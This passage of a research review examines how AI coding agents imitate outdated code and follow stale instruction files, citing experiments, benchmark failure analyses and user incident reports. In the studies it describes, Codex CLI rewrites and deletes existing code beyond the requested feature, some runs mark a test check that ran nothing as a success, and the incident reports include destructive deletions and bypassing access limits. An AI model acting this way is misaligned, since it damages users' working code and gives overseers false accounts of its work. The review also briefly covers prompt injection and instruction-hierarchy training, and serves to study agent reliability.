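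The study doesn't explain why the "list" file had so much influence. It may have been because that file most closely matched the request. The new endpoint reads a task and returns it, and "list" was the only one of the three whose main job was to read tasks. If that explanation is right, an agent looks for the existing function most like the one it must write and pays less attention to the rest.

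Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, the agents followed the local pattern in all 945 trials that passed the tests and had a classifiable result. For the response format, they followed it in 355 of 417. Most exceptions came from Sonnet, which never used the `"data"` wrapper in the Go project, even when every local endpoint had it. Changing the sibling files had no detectable effect in any project.

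The task files were closer to the new endpoint in both subject and location, so the trials can't separate the effects of the two. In the earlier display-name example, the abandoned `profile_next` directory is about profile pages, like the request, but it is separate from the live profile page. Zhu and colleagues' results don't indicate whether an agent would imitate the abandoned directory or the live page.

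### Copying without an instruction to copy

Agents also imitate existing code when nobody tells them to, even when that code is harmful. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from five C and C++ projects where there had once been a known memory-safety flaw. Agents had to write the missing code from a short description. In one version of each task, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and in the other it was less secure, for instance because it didn't check the input's size. The basic instructions did not mention the similar code.

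All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and the largest was 49. The agents included recent ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so better models have not removed the problem.

Sun and colleagues also had agents write new web applications beside existing ones unrelated to the task. Whether those neighbors were secure or insecure made a difference of at most 12.5 points. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but the pattern resembles the one Zhu and colleagues found, in which closely related code had much more influence than code that was only nearby.

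When asked to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its choice doesn't prove what caused it, but here it is consistent with the experiment. Telling the agents to follow the existing style made the copying worse. Warning them about existing code or about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

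An agent that copies flaws it can recognize will probably also copy outdated conventions, because they are usually harmless in themselves and harder to spot.

### Rules and examples

A developer who wants the agent to depart from the existing code can state a rule or show an example. Zhu and colleagues compared these two methods with Sonnet and gpt-6-sol, using the task identifier and the response format as test cases. All six existing endpoints used the opposite of the option the researchers wanted. A trial succeeded if the agent used the desired option and its code passed the tests.

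| Guidance in the task description | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The code example always worked for gpt-6-sol. For Sonnet, it worked in 8 of 15 trials on the response format and in none of 15 on identifiers. An example on its own doesn't show whether it should replace the existing pattern or is just another way of doing the same thing. The rule made this clear by naming the desired option and giving it precedence over the existing code. Because the example included no statement about precedence, the comparison doesn't show how well a rule would work without one.

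The rule worked equally well in an instruction file, succeeding in 60 of 60 trials. In the four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the success rate from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. All of these rules were up to date and deliberately contradicted the code. The next section covers rules that have themselves gone stale.

### An API that has mostly migrated

Zhu and colleagues did not test real unfinished migrations, so applying their results to one is an inference. Suppose a company's web API covers ten resources, such as customers, invoices and tasks. The team is changing all identifiers from numbers to strings. Nine resources have moved, but the three task endpoints have not:

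```python
# customers/list.py, already migrated
return [{"id": str(c.id), "name": c.name} for c in customers]

# tasks/list.py, not yet migrated
return [{"id": t.id, "title": t.title} for t in tasks]
```

A developer asks an agent to add an endpoint that returns a single task. A person who knows about the migration can tell from the nine converted resources that the project is moving to the new convention, but the agent will probably follow the three old task files. In the closest arrangement that Zhu and colleagues tested, every task file used numbers and every project file used strings, and none of the 60 trials produced a string.

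The experiment had one migrated resource rather than nine, and perhaps a large enough majority would change the result. But there is little sign of this. Going from one project file to three barely increased the files' influence, and the agents in the transcripts had seen the conflict before they chose the local pattern.

If the inference holds, agents will keep adding old-style code to the resources that migrate last, as long as the team adds features to them. The new endpoint would work and pass its tests, but it would add to the technical debt by leaving the team four task files to convert instead of three.

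Copying the old pattern can be the right choice. A program that already uses the task endpoints expects numbers and might break if a new endpoint returned strings. The team may also prefer to keep all the task endpoints consistent and convert them together. In these cases the agent would be right only by luck, because it would have copied the old pattern even if the team had wanted every new endpoint to use strings.

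Agents' choices are harder to predict when a resource is itself half converted. With two of three task files on the new pattern, agents adopted it in 49% of trials overall. For identifiers, gpt-6-sol adopted it in anywhere from none to all of 15 trials, depending on which two files had changed. A team that converts one file at a time could therefore see agents switch between new-style and old-style code from week to week.

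Agents might copy old code less often in real repositories than in the experiment, because real repositories may contain deprecation notices, recent commits or other signs of which version is current, and developers may not tell the agent to follow existing conventions. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that leaving out that instruction would reduce the copying but not end it. Agents could copy old code more often when a team is replacing a widely used public library, because much of their training data, like the local files, would use the old version.

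For the task endpoint, the easiest fix would be to state in the request which kind of identifier to use and that this choice overrides the existing files. Only someone who knows about the migration could write that instruction.

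## What does an agent do when the written instructions have fallen behind the code?

Zhu and colleagues found that agents tend to follow a written rule over the existing code, which helps a team as long as the rule is current. If the team changes its practice and nobody updates the instruction file, agents start every session with the old rule and tend to follow it even when the code follows the new practice.

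### How often instruction files fall behind

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 public repositories for references to code that no longer exists. They flagged at least one such reference in 23.0% of the repositories.

They used DOCER, an existing program for checking README files and wikis. It picks out everything in the current instruction file that looks like the name of a function, constant, script or path. It then searches for each name in two snapshots of the source code, one from the commit that first added the instruction file and one from the present. A name that occurs in the old snapshot but not in the new one counts as stale. DOCER discards names that occur in neither, because they probably never referred to code.

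DOCER found 18,048 names in the old snapshots, 230 of which had since disappeared. Those 230 came from 82 repositories, most often one per repository. One project's AGENTS.md pointed to a conversion script that no longer existed, and the Copilot instructions in a Microsoft project named a library that the project had dropped.

The method raises false alarms and also misses stale references. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged names by hand and found 32 real cases, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear ones. The false alarms came from ordinary English words that had once happened to appear in the source code. If every flagged repository had a single flagged name and 64% of those were real, the share of affected repositories would be nearer 15% than the reported 23.0%. DOCER misses references to any code that did not yet exist when the team first committed the instruction file. It also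 can't check statements about conventions, such as "use `print` for status messages", because no name in that line disappears when a team switches to `logging`. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

Other evidence suggests that many teams never update these files after writing them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a finding from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) that 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories never changed after their first commit. An unchanged file may still be accurate, especially if it is new. Xu and Wu also found stale lines in busy projects. After the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file of agent instructions in its repository listed React 18 for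 another 13 days. In the repository of OpenAI's Codex, an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to update a document for 24 days after someone had deleted that document.

### A wrong standard compared with no standard

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, measured how much harm a wrong rule does. Agents received twelve small programming tasks, one at a time, in a workspace whose existing code showed how to handle ten recurring details, each of which had a better and a worse form. For example, code can store money as a whole number of cents or as a floating-point number, which can introduce rounding errors, and it can record a time with or without its time zone.

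The researchers ran ten trials in each of three conditions: a written standard that agreed with the code, no written standard, and a written standard that required the worse forms even though the code used the better ones.

| Written standard | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Requires the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

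The wrong standard was therefore worse than none. In a separate set of 39 trials, agents followed the document on every contested decision, whether it required the better form or the worse one, so they were not just writing good code that happened to match the document.

The 33% is surprisingly low, given that the existing code showed the better form. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, agents copied uniform existing code almost every time, but their task descriptions told them to follow the project's conventions. That instruction may explain much of the difference, although the two studies also used different tasks.

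Mohammadi and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and they had to rebuild the no-standard condition because every task in its first version still told the agent to reread the missing standard. This suggests that the tasks in the other two conditions contained the same reminder. If so, the agents were following a direct request to consult the document, and the results may overstate the influence of a file that is only loaded at the start of a session. The wrong standard was also never accurate, because the researchers wrote it to contradict the code. The experiment therefore only approximates the effect of a file that became outdated as the code changed.

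Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it. This holds for a file whose contested rules are all wrong, as in their experiment. But a real file more often has one bad line among many good ones, and deleting the file would discard the good ones too. *A Few Pages of Markdown* reports that, among repositories whose developers adopted coding agents, the decline in code quality was almost entirely in those with no committed instructions. The study is observational, and teams that write instructions may be more careful in general, but its result gives little support for deleting a whole file because of one bad line.

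### Agents that notice the conflict and follow the file

Xu and Wu tested whether agents follow an outdated instruction file because they overlook its conflict with the code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file, and asked agents to add a feature to each. Every feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or `logging`. The existing code consistently used one convention, and the file prescribed the other. They used 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions, so that an agent's own preference for `logging`, for example, would favor the file in some projects and the code in others.

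The study tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on each project twice with the instruction file alone and twice with an extra sentence that gave precedence to the existing code, for a total of 320 runs.

| Result | Claude Code, file only | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex CLI, file only | Codex CLI, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
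| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Final replies that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the stale file. The rate was 86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex CLI. The remaining choices matched either the existing code or neither convention.

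Claude Code had clearly noticed the conflict. It usually told the user that the existing code worked differently, then used the file's convention anyway. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and said they "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the working code as the part that was wrong. A reviewer who reads the final reply would at least learn about the problem.

Codex CLI rarely gave such a warning, and in a quarter of its runs it changed the code to match AGENTS.md. In these runs it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, although the user had asked only for a new feature. In a task-board project called `kanbanlite`, the agent replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain strings, as AGENTS.md prescribed. The project's tests import `Column`, so they could no longer run. When the researchers restored each project's original tests after the rewrites, the tests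 failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

Agents followed some kinds of rules more often than others. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and handle configuration. The study doesn't establish why. The model may have been less likely to follow a wrong convention when it could cause a real error, but the agents Mohammadi and colleagues tested did use floating-point numbers for money when their standard required it.

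### One added sentence

The extra sentence was in the developer's personal instruction file, which applies to every project on that machine. It told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code wherever documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 658 of 720 choices (91.4%) matched the existing code, up from 4.2% without it. No agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed its tests. The runs were also slightly faster and used slightly fewer tool calls.

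This is a large effect for one sentence, and nobody has to find the stale line first. The agent's reports also give the team a list of conflicts to use when correcting the file. However, the experiment didn't test the precedence rule and the reporting requirement separately. Having to report each inconsistency might make an agent compare the file and the code more carefully, so the precedence rule might work less well alone.

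According to Anthropic, when a personal rule and a project rule conflict, Claude "may follow either one". Claude Code did much better than you would expect from that warning. Xu and Wu think the sentence works because it directly addresses disagreements between documentation and code, while a line about `print` addresses only status messages. Their explanation is plausible, but they tried only one wording.

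In all 40 projects, the code was current and the file was out of date. During an unfinished migration, however, the file may describe the new design while the code still follows the old one, and the sentence would then favor the outdated code.

### Does the instruction hierarchy explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behavior to the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of inputs that models learn in training. A model receives text from several sources, including the company that runs the service, the user, and tools that fetch web pages or open files. Because an attacker can hide a command in a web page (prompt injection), developers train models to give instructions from trusted sources priority over any text that a tool returns.

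Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains it. Their order is system, developer, user and then tool. For each source in turn, the rule keeps only the responses that also satisfy the new source's instructions, unless this would leave none:

```
allowed = all possible responses
for source in [system, developer, user, tool]:
    narrower = responses in allowed that also satisfy source
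    if narrower is not empty:
        allowed = narrower
```

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Instruction files rank above existing code in this ordering because of how each reaches the model. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md into a user message, with an introduction that tells the model to follow the instructions exactly. Codex CLI also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without the emphatic wording. Existing code arrives as tool output, and only when the agent opens a file. In the earlier example, the rule therefore first keeps the responses that use `print`. If the `logging` calls in the code count as a competing demand, no remaining response satisfies it, so the model ignores that demand.

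Xu and Wu derived two predictions from this account, and both held. The first was that agents would follow the stale file even when they had noticed the conflict. The second was that adding a sentence that gives precedence to the code would reverse the result, because agents would treat that sentence as an instruction too. The emphatic introduction in Claude Code can't be the whole cause, since Codex CLI followed the file even more often without it.

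Another explanation fits both results. A developer who finds `print` in the team's rules and `logging` in the code might reasonably conclude that the rules describe what the team wants and that nobody has updated the code yet. An agent could draw the same conclusion without training in the instruction hierarchy. Claude Code's remark that the modules "go against CLAUDE.md" is consistent with this explanation, and the added sentence would also correct the mistake if this explanation is right.

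The hierarchy alone also doesn't explain why the agents Mohammadi and colleagues tested always followed the written standard over the code. The standard was in STYLE.md, which neither Claude Code nor Codex loads by default. The agents probably opened it with a tool, in which case it arrived as tool output, just as the code did. A reminder in the task to reread the standard could have given it the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the cause was authority, the difference between prose and code, or the order in which the agents read the two.

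OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, supports part of the account. It gives tool output no authority by default and tells models to treat any instructions in it as information. Under that rule, existing code has no authority, but it is still evidence of how a project works. The document also says that a user who requests a feature implicitly gives authority to AGENTS and README files and to relevant code comments, except for instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. It tells models to state their assumptions clearly when they proceed on a guess. Codex CLI didn't mention the conflict in 78 of 80 runs, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

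*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence. In 916 runs with nine older models, it placed contradictory rules in different parts of an agent's input and swapped their positions to balance the comparison. System prompts, project files and user instructions tied for the highest priority, above descriptions of tools and of skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks). If models simply followed whatever came last, the user's instruction would have ranked first alone. The source of a rule therefore seems to matter, although only six of the nine models showed the full order individually.

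This experiment and the training data of Guo and colleagues both include conflicts between rules, but neither includes a conflict between a rule and working code that contains no instruction. A direct test would keep the wording of a stale rule the same and change only how it reached the model, for instance by loading it automatically in some runs and having the agent open it with a tool in others. Until someone runs that test, the hierarchy is a plausible cause of the behavior, but the effect of the added sentence is better established.

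### A test command that tests nothing

The stale rules in these experiments were artificial, and an agent could follow them without getting an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three stale lines from real projects, each naming a path that had moved.

One was in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs. Its AGENTS.md gives this command for running one group of tests:

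```
pytest tests/ifds
```

In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They edited AGENTS.md twice afterwards without correcting the command.

To see what difference this made, the researchers reversed a condition in pyflow's code, which caused one test to fail, and asked Claude Code to fix the bug. In the run they describe in detail, the agent searched for the faulty code, read it and corrected it, in three tool calls. To check the repair, it ran the documented command but sent the output through `tail`, a program that shows only the last lines of a text:

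```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The folder no longer existed, so `pytest` ran no tests and exited with an error. But when a command line joins two programs in this way, the shell normally reports only the result of the last one. `tail` had displayed a few lines successfully, so Claude Code recorded the call as a success. The displayed text did show that no tests had run, and the agent needed two more attempts to test the repair properly. The whole run took six tool calls, compared with four when AGENTS.md had the correct path and five when the line was deleted. The agent fixed the bug and passed the final tests in all three versions, so an evaluation based only on the result would have rated them equally.

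In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as an error. Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, and in none of its runs with the corrected command.

### When a stale path matters

The full experiment used 22 tasks, two models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and three versions of each line, for 732 runs. The second project was cog, which packages machine-learning models and whose instructions name the wrong file for a central piece of code. The third was aghub, whose steps for adding a component begin in a folder that has moved.

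| Project and kind of line | Used the old path, stale line | Used the old path, corrected line | Used the old path, line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| cog, code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| aghub, procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Agents relied on an instruction line with a stale path when the task required what the line described. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the documented test command. No cog task needed the file that had moved, and no agent looked for it, even though the outdated line was in its context throughout.

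In aghub, whether agents went to the old folder depended on how specific the bug report was. If the report mentioned only a general area of the program, they went there in 39 of 40 runs. If it named the faulty function, Haiku did so in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. Sonnet's result is odd because the report also gave the function's current module. The agents almost never explained where they had found the old path. They mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only 2 of the 133 runs that used a stale path.

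This helps explain why agents followed outdated conventions so much more consistently. Xu and Wu designed every feature so that the agent had to make the choices covered by the file. An agent can't write a status message without choosing how to output it, but it can fix many bugs without visiting a particular folder. When the pyflow tasks required the documented command, agents used it in 98% of runs, which is at least as often as they followed the stale conventions.

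An agent also tends to notice a stale path, because the folder it looks for doesn't exist. It can then search for the new one, and agents reached the right place in 130 of the 133 runs, usually within a few calls. By contrast, a program that uses `print` instead of `logging` still runs, so no error prompts the agent to reconsider. Outdated conventions therefore harm the finished code, while outdated paths mostly create extra work along the way.

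Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three lines in three repositories, so this comparison can't separate the effect of instruction type from other differences between the projects. The misplaced file in cog might well have misled agents too if a task had needed it.

### The interest on one stale line

In terms of technical debt, the principal of pyflow's stale command is a one-line correction. The interest for Sonnet was about two tool calls per run, since it averaged 7.8 calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. If *N* is the number of sessions, *p* the share that reach the stale line and *c* the extra calls each time, then:

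```
interest = N × p × c
         = 500 × 1 × 2
         = 1,000 extra tool calls
```

These 500 sessions would therefore make 1,000 extra calls if all of them used the command. But many tasks in a repository won't involve this group of tests. If one session in five runs those tests, the total falls to 200 extra calls. Even then, a correction that took an agent ten tool calls would save that many after 25 sessions, on average.

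The figure of two calls is uncertain. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They could not detect an increase for Haiku, whose runs varied widely, or for either model across the cog or aghub tasks as a whole. Counting calls also leaves out the risk that a check runs no tests but appears to succeed. If Sonnet's rate of 19 in 40 held over 500 such sessions, the first attempt to test the repair would run no tests in about 240 of them. The agents in the experiment went on to test properly, but an agent that stopped after that first attempt would deliver an untested repair.

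Sonnet still averaged 7.8 calls with the line deleted, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even after the researchers had removed every mention of it from the instructions. They avoided the old paths in every run only when the line was corrected.

No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In 21 of the 133 runs that used a stale path, the agent's final reply mentioned the mismatch, but none of those replies suggested fixing the file. The user had asked only for a bug fix, so leaving the file alone was defensible, but the next session would start with the same wrong line.

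## What do studies of failed agent runs show, and what do they miss?

In the experiments in the last two sections, researchers planted outdated code or instructions and watched what agents did. Other researchers have collected runs that failed on ordinary programming tasks and sorted them by cause. These studies cover thousands of runs, but none of the categories described below is specifically for editing a dead, superseded or duplicate copy, so we don't know how often agents do this.

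Many of the studies use SWE-bench or one of its successors. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench as a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a bug report or similar request and a copy of the repository as it was when somebody filed the request. The agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs the project's tests on the result. Each task also includes a reference patch, the fix that the project's developers wrote, so researchers can see how close a failed run came. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked.

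### Finding the right code

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, separated failure to find the right code from failure to fix it. (The study comes from AWS AI Labs and Monash University, though Columbia University also lists it among its benchmarks, as DAPLab's *Coherence Collapse* (2026).) They analyzed 16,758 runs by seven models in three agent programs: SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent. For each run, they calculated three fractions:

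```
search = files in the reference patch that the agent opened     / all files in the patch
read   = functions in the reference patch that the agent viewed / all functions in the patch
edit   = functions in the reference patch that the agent edited / all functions in the patch
```

They assigned each failed run to the first of these stages at which the fraction fell below one half. If all three fractions were at least one half, the agent had edited the right place but written the wrong code. The results for SWE-agent were:

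| Model and benchmark | Failed runs | Missed the files | Missed the functions | Edited elsewhere | Edited the right place wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 163 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 253 | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| All seven models, SWE-bench Verified | 1,607 | 19.3% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 208 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
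| All seven models, PolyBench Verified | 1,959 | 47.0% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

Kim and colleagues emphasize that capable models usually fail after finding the right code, which matches their SWE-bench results. But on PolyBench, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, about 60% of GPT-5's failures came before it had viewed enough of the right functions. Finding the code is evidently still a problem in some repositories.

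Failing to find the right file is a bigger problem for small models. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a language model judged where each unsuccessful SWE-bench run first went wrong. The 30-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-3 failed to find the right file in 56.3% of its unsuccessful runs. When the 550-billion-parameter version failed, it usually reached the right lines and then wrote a faulty patch.

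Older results need caution because agents have changed quickly. Liu and colleagues examined 150 issues that at least one of three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to solve. The best tool, OpenHands, solved 53% of SWE-bench Verified. A tool that followed a fixed sequence of steps often failed early, while looking for the code to fix, whereas the agents more often got stuck in loops during the repair. According to *RepoLaunch* (2026), one kind of loop, repeated failed edits, accounted for 23.4% of GPT-4's failures in the original SWE-agent study but less than 4% among newer models. Failure to locate the relevant code remained a major cause of unsolved issues.

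### Failing after finding it

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at 914 SWE-agent failures in which the agent had reached and edited the right place. They sorted the failures with a fixed rule based on features of the edits, such as how much of the reference patch they reproduced. In 39.7%, the agent reached the right code but then abandoned or overwrote its progress, which they call coherence collapse. Another 33.0% had faulty logic in the right place, and in 17.6% the agent changed the wrong function in the right file. Most of the rest were incomplete fixes.

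In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference patch and later undid it. Kim and colleagues restored those five patches, and all of them passed the tests. The rule for coherence collapse doesn't distinguish between reasons for undoing work, so an agent that fixed a live function, found an old copy that worked differently and changed the function back would look like any other case.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 repositories. Each task starts with one request and adds requirements in stages, and the agent can receive up to two failure reports per stage. Twelve models, all running in Claude Code, completed an average of 64.1% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 72.1%.

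The researchers reviewed all 263 runs that still failed at the end and gave each one a primary cause, the earliest mistake that explained the outcome:

| Primary cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Behavior or interface differs from the request | 26.6% |
| The program no longer builds or runs | 26.2% |
| The new logic exists, but the part the user works with doesn't use it | 21.7% |
| Parts of the program hold inconsistent versions of the same information | 14.8% |
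| Part of the request is missing | 4.9% |
| A later change broke something that had worked | 4.9% |
| The agent didn't find the relevant code | 0.4% |
| The agent stopped without a relevant implementation | 0.4% |

Only one run failed mainly because the agent didn't find the relevant code. This doesn't rule out edits to the wrong copy, because a reviewer could easily have classified such an edit as logic that the user's part of the program doesn't use.

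In 75.3% of the failures, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would see or tested a substitute, such as a helper function. One agent's test of an internal routine for merging data passed, but the live endpoint still behaved the old way. Editing an unused copy of the code would produce the same result, though the paper doesn't say whether this program had two copies.

### Wrong assumptions

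An agent that mistakes an abandoned copy for the live one has made a false assumption, which is a common kind of error. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every run.

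The researchers identified the error that led to each failed run. The most common, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment. Lack of knowledge accounted for 24.0% and neglect of a stated requirement for 14.9%. In a further 4.1% of runs, the agent continued despite evidence against its assumption, and in 3.7% it acted before making basic checks.

These errors usually came early. In the median failed run, which had 27 steps, the decisive error came at step 7, but the first sign of trouble was visible only around step 16. In one example, an agent tried to enter a repository's folder with a command that failed silently. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until it tried to commit the files.

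### Partial fixes in Kubernetes

In May 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published a small comparison that comes closer to the problem of duplicate code. It used nine bugs in Kubernetes, a large open-source system for running software across many machines. Developers had proposed fixes for all nine, but the project had not yet accepted them.

Claude Opus 4.6 received only the bug reports and had five minutes for each. In separate setups, it had snippets from a search index, a local copy of the code, or both. The engineer who ran the comparison graded each patch against the developers' own fix, checking, for example, whether it was in the right place and changed everything necessary.

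The search index helped the agent find code, but incomplete fixes were the most common failure. For a bug in the sorting of container records, the agent with only snippets corrected one sorting routine and missed a second. For a storage bug, the code already contained part of the fix, and the two agents with a local copy saw that part and stopped without making the other necessary change. One of them used its full five minutes, so lack of time may have contributed. An unfinished migration could mislead an agent in the same way, because the completed part makes the work look done.

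Agents also introduced duplication. For the sorting bug, the developers used an existing field that counted restarts, but the agent added a new one in all three setups. Nine bugs are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and the developers' fixes could still have changed in review.

### Incidents that users reported

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied problems from everyday use. They collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning unintended harm during normal work. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity.

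Each incident could have several labels. The most common were violating an instruction or constraint (40.4%), destructive operations such as deleting files (24.5%) and bypassing access limits (18.3%). "Contextual forgetting", in which an agent loses track of the project's state or earlier instructions, applied to 89 incidents (16.3%).

One of those 89 clearly involved a stale artifact. An agent relied on an eight-day-old CLAUDE.md file without checking the production code, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a feature that already existed. "Forgetting" doesn't describe this well, since the agent had read the file and the file was wrong. Reports of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to handle longer texts may be one reason, but that ability would not by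 itself correct an outdated file.

These figures aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many successful runs there were. The reviewers also excluded ordinary bugs that had no operational impact, so they would usually have left out a case where an agent edited an unused copy of the code and didn't fix the real bug.

### Where an edit to the wrong copy would count

An edit to the wrong copy could fall into any of several broad categories:

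| Study | Nearest category | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Logic that the user's part of the program doesn't use | New code that the agent forgot to connect |
| Feng and colleagues | Inconsistent versions of the same information | Components that were never copies of each other |
| Kim and colleagues | Viewed the right functions but edited elsewhere | Any edit in the wrong place, whether or not the code there is live |
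| Zhao and colleagues | Unverified assumption | Mistakes about folders, permissions or the task itself |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Contextual forgetting | Ignoring instructions from earlier in a session |

Other studies use even broader labels. *SWE-EVO* (2025) has one called "incorrect implementation". *SWE-Compass* (2025), which sampled 600 failed runs from each of three models, has one for incomplete solutions and side effects. An edit to a dead copy could fall under either label.

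The shares of these categories don't set an upper limit on how often agents edit dead copies, because a single study may split that mistake across several categories. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, an agent that edited a dead copy would count as having missed the file if it never opened the live one, and as having edited elsewhere if it had read both. To label the mistake correctly, a reviewer would have to check whether anything calls the edited code, which neither the reference patch nor a failed test shows directly.

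### What tests can detect

Studies of failed runs also leave out every run that passed. Suppose a repository contains three functions with the same name:

```
billing/dates.py       due_date()   called by the invoice page
reports/dates.py       due_date()   called by the monthly report
billing_old/dates.py   due_date()   called by nothing
```

A bug report complains that customers in Tokyo see due dates that are a day early. Both live functions have the bug, but the benchmark's test checks only the invoice page. Whether the test detects an agent's mistake depends on what the agent does:

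| What the agent does | Final tests | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the dead copy | Fail | The failed test, then a search for callers |
| Edits one of two live copies | Pass if they cover only that copy | A test of the other copy |
| Adds a feature in the old style | Pass | A check of which style the new code uses |
| Follows a stale command, then recovers | Pass | The record of the agent's steps |

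If the agent edits the unused copy, `billing_old/dates.py`, the invoice page stays wrong and the test fails. The agent may still report success, because it can call the function it just repaired and get the right date.

If the agent repairs only `billing/dates.py`, one of two live copies, the test passes while the monthly report remains wrong. Something similar happens on SWE-bench. Kim and colleagues found 106 successful runs, 8.6% of the total, in which the agent edited less than 80% of the functions in the reference patch. They inspected ten runs with especially low overlap. In some, the agent made only part of the change, and in others it found a valid alternative. They don't say how many of the 106 belonged to each group.

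Now suppose the team is replacing `due_date()` with a new function, `local_date()`, and asks the agent for a reminder email. The agent calls `due_date()` and corrects the time zone itself. The email shows the right date, so the test passes, but the team has one more use of the old function to replace. More thorough tests of the email wouldn't catch this, because both versions of the code produce the same text. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues couldn't rely on tests to show which convention an agent had followed.

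An agent that recovers from an outdated test command, as in the pyflow runs, still passes the final tests, so only its extra steps reveal the problem. Agents often recover from errors of all kinds; Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

The effect on a benchmark can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, ten fall into each of these four situations and 60 have no such problem. If the tests cover only one live copy and the agent makes no other mistakes, ten runs fail and the benchmark score is 90%. A study of the failed runs would examine only those ten, although leftovers caused trouble in 40.

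### Which repositories and tasks benchmarks include

The repositories in SWE-bench are well maintained but still contain some stale artifacts. Each task uses a snapshot of a whole project, including any deprecated code it had at the time. The selection of tasks probably matters more than the condition of the repositories.

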